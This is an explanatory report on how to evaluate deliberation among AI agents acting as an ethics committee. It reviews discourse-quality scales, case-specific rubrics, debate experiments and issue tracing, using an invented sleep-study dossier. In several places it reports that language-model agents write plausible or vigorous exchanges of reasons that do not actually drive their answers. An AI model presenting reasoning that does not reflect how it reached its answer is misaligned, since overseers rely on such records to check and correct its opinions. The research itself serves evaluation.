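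A qualitative study that avoids scores, as Mirror's did, can still include counts. For example, it could report that experts preferred the committee's review in six cases, preferred the single reviewer's in three and judged one a tie, and that they found a serious omission in two of the committee's reviews and four of the single reviewer's. These counts show how common a theme was in the study, but they are not estimates for all dossiers.

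If experts find no invented safeguards in ten committee reports, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten reports would be clean about 5% of the time. To measure a rare but serious failure, an ethics office would do better to test hundreds of dossiers for it than to ask a panel for a general preference on ten.

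## Judging the deliberation from its transcript

Experts who compare only the finished reviews can't see how a committee reached its opinion. If a review omits a concern, they don't know whether a reviewer answered it or everyone forgot it. Human committees keep records partly so that other people can inspect the reasons for their opinions. An AI committee can save every word, so its record can be far more complete than minutes.

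A reader can check from the transcript whether the arguments are sound. It is much harder to tell whether they produced the committee's opinion, because language models can write a plausible exchange of reasons that has no effect on their answers.

### Instruments made for people

The best-known tool for scoring discussions is the Discourse Quality Index, which Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003 for parliamentary debates. For each speech, coders record whether the speaker could take part freely, how fully the speaker justified a demand, and whether the justification appealed to the common good. They also score respect for the groups affected, for other people's demands and for counterarguments, and note whether the speaker offered a compromise.

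*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) adapts parts of the index for AI discussions and adds reciprocity, which measures whether a turn responds to an earlier point. The table applies this version to invented remarks about the sleep study.

| Item | Scale | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0–3 | Recruitment must change. | Recruitment must change, because the professor grades these students and will know who refused. |
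| Common good | 0–2 | Our department needs this study. | Students everywhere need to be able to trust research. |
| Respect | 0–2 | The legal expert's worry is absurd. | The legal expert has a fair point about withdrawal, although the form covers it. |
| Reciprocity | 0–1 | A remark that ignores the discussion so far | A reply to a particular earlier point |

The Ethics Consultation Quality Assessment Tool, which Pearlman and colleagues published in 2016, is closer to the work of an ethics committee. Trained raters use it to judge a hospital ethics consultation from its written record. They examine the ethics question, the information specific to the case, the ethical analysis, and the conclusions or recommendations, then make an overall judgement instead of adding up points.

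Raters could apply these four elements to both a committee's report and a single reviewer's, because none of them requires a conversation. Raters could also penalise a review that misread the dossier, even though such a review might score well for justification and respect on the Discourse Quality Index. But a well-written record can hide a poor discussion, especially if the same secretary agent writes every report.

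### High scores without an exchange

Jang and colleagues had six agents hold three rounds of discussion on policy questions from South Korean surveys. As a control, the same agents wrote the same number of turns without seeing what the others wrote. Two models from other developers scored the texts that GPT-6-sol agents wrote in both conditions.

| | Discussion | Each agent writing alone |
|---|---|---|
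| Justification (0–3) | 1.95 | 2.15 |
| Common good (0–2) | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Respect (0–2) | 1.25 | 1.28 |

The agents that never read a colleague's argument scored slightly higher on all three items. In five of the six models tested, groups ended with nearly the same split of opinion whether or not agents read each other's arguments. Reciprocity rose from 0.70 in the first round of discussion to 0.94 in the third, but agents can answer each other without changing their minds. Average reciprocity was 0.96 in groups where nobody changed sides and 0.85 in groups where 47% of agents did.

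The scores are also imprecise. Two of the researchers separately coded 105 turns, and their agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.64 for respect but only 0.19 for justification. GPT-6-sol gave its own discussions 2.75 for justification, far above the other models' 1.95.

Another problem is that AI discussions tend to get similarly good scores, so the scores are little help in choosing between two systems. In *Evaluating AI Dialogue with the Discourse Quality Index* (2025), the average scores for 60 discussions by Claude 3.5 agents stayed between 8.20 and 8.50, whatever the facilitator's personality. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, used an automated version of the index on 1,320 discussions by groups of five agents. The discussions averaged 2.94 out of 4, almost the same as the 2.98 for people in a European deliberative poll, but the human scores varied more than three times as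 much.

Flechtner also measured whether discussion made a group's reasoning more consistent, using the Deliberative Reason Index. Before and after the discussion, participants rate statements about the issue and rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, the index compares how closely their ratings agree with how closely their rankings agree:

DRI = 1 − 2 × average of |ρ(ratings) − ρ(rankings)|

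Here ρ is the rank correlation between two people's answers. If their ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.2, the index for that pair is 1 − 2 × 0.4, or 0.2. Two people can disagree about everything and still get the maximum of 1, as long as they disagree as much about the policies as about the considerations.

In 12 citizens' assemblies, discussion raised the index by 0.099 on average. AI groups with detailed instructions on how to deliberate gained 0.029 more than agents that took the survey twice without discussion, and the confidence interval included zero. On some contested topics, such as Swiss healthcare reform, the index fell. The agents began with much more similar views than the people did, so they had less to reconcile. But in a small pilot, personas based on real participants' answers made the agents' starting views more varied than the people's and still did not improve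 the index.

An ethics committee would need a new set of statements and options for each case, so this measure suits a small study better than routine use. It also covers only how a group relates considerations that someone has already written down, so a committee could score well and still miss the most serious issue in the dossier.

### Criteria for a particular case

A coder can't learn from a general scale which considerations a good discussion of the sleep study should contain. *MoReBench* (2025) solves this with separate criteria for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Fifty-three experts, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria, with at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each set. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations. The rest cover whether the reasoning is clear, whether it explains how the considerations bear on each other,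 and whether the resulting advice is helpful and harmless.

Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3. For the sleep study, an expert might give +3 to "notes that the professor will learn which students refused" and −3 to "advises hiding the location tracking from participants". The best possible answer meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative one. The researchers score both the final answer and the text that a reasoning model writes before answering, although some companies release only a summary of that text.

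The criteria do not seem to favour one verdict over another. Two groups of experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas, and the arguments' average scores, 0.53 and 0.55, did not differ significantly. A language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Its F1 score against human graders was about 76 out of 100 in its worst category, so small differences between systems may be due to grading errors.

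Length is a bigger problem, because a committee's transcript can be twenty times as long as a single review. *MoReBench* has a stricter version of its score, which multiplies the average score by 1,000 characters divided by the average length of the answers. A committee with 20,000-character transcripts would keep only a twentieth of its score, which is too harsh. Evaluators could instead apply the criteria to final reports of equal length, then use the transcript to trace where each point came from.

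*MoReBench* has models reason about a dilemma without asking them for a complete list of considerations. For 100 of the dilemmas, *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) therefore has models write the criteria themselves, as the human experts did, and checks which of the experts' points they include. This task is closer to issue identification, and a committee could do it both with and without discussion.

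### One analyst's reading of ADEPT

Besides scoring a discussion, a careful reader can describe how its arguments developed. Zohny did this for ADEPT's two debates about ventilators. Gemini 2.5 Pro first listed each persona's arguments from the transcripts, along with the principles it invoked, its reasons for voting and any shifts in its position. Zohny then compared each segment of this analysis with the transcript, checked the quotations, corrected mistakes and added what the model had missed. Finally, he compared the two debates to see how the four personas that took part in both had changed their reasoning.

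Checking a model's summary against the transcript is sensible, but Zohny was the only analyst, and he had also designed ADEPT. Someone who starts from a summary will probably catch false statements more reliably than omissions. A second analyst might also have noticed that the abstract gives the wrong number of changed votes.

Interpretations need a second reader even more than facts do. Whether the Legal Arbiter or the Deontologist seems to have swayed the nurse depends on which argument the reader connects with the changed vote. Two analysts could separately mark the turn that seems to have prompted each change and compare their answers, as coders do with experts' comments. Zohny published the full transcripts, so other researchers can still do this. Even if the analysts agreed, they would have identified only a likely influence, because the transcript doesn't show the computation behind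 a persona's vote.

### Loud disagreement and stable answers

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) directly tested how agents' words relate to their positions. Committees of two or three agents discussed 50 survey questions on political and social issues, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. Some committees used one model, some used three models from the same family, and some mixed GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from different developers. Each agent first answered alone. Then, in each turn of the debate, it replied to a colleague, reported how far it agreed with them, and stated its current answer. The instructions for a turn were friendly (seek common ground), neutral, or hostile (test every position and don't agree without a substantive reason).

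Qian measured the same debates in five ways, which the paper calls layers.

| Layer | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement that the agents reported | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
| Agreement that another model found in the text | Same as the agent's own label in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| Change of answer from one turn to the next | 4.1–5.2% of comparisons in two-agent debates |
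| Strength of the position, from the models' output probabilities | Support for the chosen answer hardly moved, but after criticism Qwen endorsed its earlier reasoning slightly less |
| First answer compared with the last | Unchanged in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The tone instruction therefore greatly affected how much the agents seemed to disagree, but few of them changed their answers. Qian also secretly instructed some agents to oppose the message they were answering. The agents that met this opposition changed their answers in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. Someone who judged the debates by their vigor would have overestimated how often the agents changed their answers.

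Jang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since 35% to 50% of their agents changed sides. The results probably differ because Qian's agents could see their own first answers during the debate, while Jang's gave theirs in a private survey. When Jang and colleagues added one line to the first prompt reminding each GPT-6-sol agent of its position, almost none changed sides. If the members of an ethics committee write separate reviews first, their discussion may therefore rarely change anyone's verdict.

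A discussion can help find issues even when the agents' answers don't change. In one of Qian's debates, two agents rejected the statement about boys and university. One challenged the other's claims that university suits everyone and is a fundamental right. The other accepted both corrections and revised its reasons but kept its answer. A correction like that would help an ethics committee even if the verdict stayed the same. Opinion surveys have no reference list of issues, so Qian's experiment can't show how often discussion makes a review more complete.

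In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) had twelve agents play the jurors from the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit a murder suspect. The agents failed to reach a unanimous verdict in 17 of 18 runs, although they cited at least six of the eight pieces of evidence in every run. The number of citations did not predict how many votes changed. A transcript full of evidence can therefore look like careful deliberation even when the evidence isn't persuading anyone.

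The experiment is a weak test of whether models can be persuaded. The role prompts specified each juror's biases and arguments and, in most runs, an initial vote, so an agent that never changed its vote may only have been following its prompt. Instructions to keep an open mind raised the average number of changed votes from two to six per run for Llama-4-Scout but made no difference for GPT-4o. Ersoz suggests that GPT-4o's heavier training to follow human preferences made it more rigid. This is only a guess, because the experiment compared two older models that differ in many other ways, with three runs per condition.

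### Measuring who influenced whom

Some researchers calculate the quality of a discussion from how the agents' positions move. Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, had agents rate a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) in every round. A language model gave each message a reasoning score *q* between 0 and 1. Four measures combine these numbers:

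- Engagement is the average of *q* × |*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁|, where *x*ₜ is an agent's rating in round *t*. It is high when agents change their ratings and give good reasons.
- Responsiveness counts changes that bring an agent closer to the average of the others' previous ratings, again weighted by *q*.
- Influence asymmetry is high when the agents mostly move towards one member's position.
- Balance is low when a group converges almost entirely in a single round, or when its disagreement repeatedly shrinks and grows.

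Each measure changed most in response to the fault it was designed to detect. For example, engagement fell by 81% when Pitre and colleagues told agents not to change their positions, and the score for evenly shared influence fell by 83% when one agent dominated. People then compared pairs of discussions about city planning and politics. The average of the four measures matched their preferences in 70% to 75% of pairs, compared with 56% to 63% for a language model judge and 51% to 57% for whether the agents reached consensus. However, people had been instructed to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which accounts for some of this agreement.

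On exam questions where most agents started with a wrong answer, groups with high scores ended with the right one in 74% of cases and groups with low scores in 40%. This difference is also partly built into the scoring, because engagement counts how often agents change their answers, and a group that starts out wrong can seldom recover unless some of them do. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) likewise links better behaviour in debates on logic puzzles to more corrected mistakes. Both studies used questions that had a correct answer.

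In ethics review, these measures could give a reviewer higher scores for giving in. Suppose the legal expert rates the sleep study −2 and two colleagues rate it 1. If the legal expert moves to 0, the distance from the colleagues' average falls from three points to one. Engagement and responsiveness then both rise, whether a colleague answered the objection or the expert yielded to the majority, unless the model that assigns *q* scores the two cases differently. The measures are safer for choosing which transcripts people should read, starting with those in which one agent had nearly all the influence.

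### Tracing each issue to its source

For a committee meant to find issues, a more useful test is to trace each concern through the record. The committee must save each member's list before the members read each other's. An evaluator then finds where each issue in the final report first appeared and checks how members handled it in later turns. The evaluator also looks for concerns on the first lists that are missing from the report, since Wan and colleagues found that facts can disappear during discussion.

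The following trace is invented. It shows what a committee might do with five concerns about the sleep study.

| Concern | First appearance | What happened next | Effect of discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students may feel unable to refuse their teacher | Two of the separate lists | Three members restated it in turns 1, 2 and 5 | Repeated |
| Location data could identify students | The medical expert's list | In turn 4, a colleague noted that many students come from small villages, and the report asked for less precise locations | Sharpened |
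| The data also show where students' partners live | Turn 6, in reply to turn 4 | The report included it | Added |
| The protocol ignores students who withdraw | The legal expert's list | In turn 3, a colleague quoted the paragraph that covers them | Dropped for a good reason |
| Nobody will tell students if the app detects signs of a sleep disorder | The medical expert's list | Nobody mentioned it | Dropped without a reason |

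If the other four concerns are the only real issues, the pooled lists contained three of them and one unfounded concern. The final report also contains three of the four, but nothing unfounded. Discussion raised precision from 75% to 100%. Coverage stayed at 75% because the committee gained the issue about partners but lost the one about sleep disorders. A secretary that checked the report against the first lists would have recovered the lost issue and brought coverage to 100%.

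For a long transcript, software can help find repetitions. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, used a model to extract the claims from each turn, then measured how close in meaning each claim was to the most similar earlier one. The highest-scoring claims included more real repetitions, but the scores matched human labels poorly for individual pairs of claims. The scores also can't be used to tell a restatement from a rebuttal or a refinement. In the invented trace, the remark about small villages might score as a near-repeat of the concern about identification, even though it led to a better recommendation. Two people should therefore classify the concerns separately, without relying on the scores.

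Even a perfect trace shows only when an issue appeared. The reviewer who mentioned the partners in turn 6 might have thought of them anyway on a second reading of the dossier. Evaluators can test this with the control Jang and colleagues used, in which each reviewer rereads the dossier and writes the same number of turns without seeing the others' contributions. Both versions need several runs. If the partners come up in nine of ten runs with discussion and two of ten without it, the discussion probably helped. If they come up in nine runs with discussion and eight without it, the reviewers mainly needed more time with the dossier.
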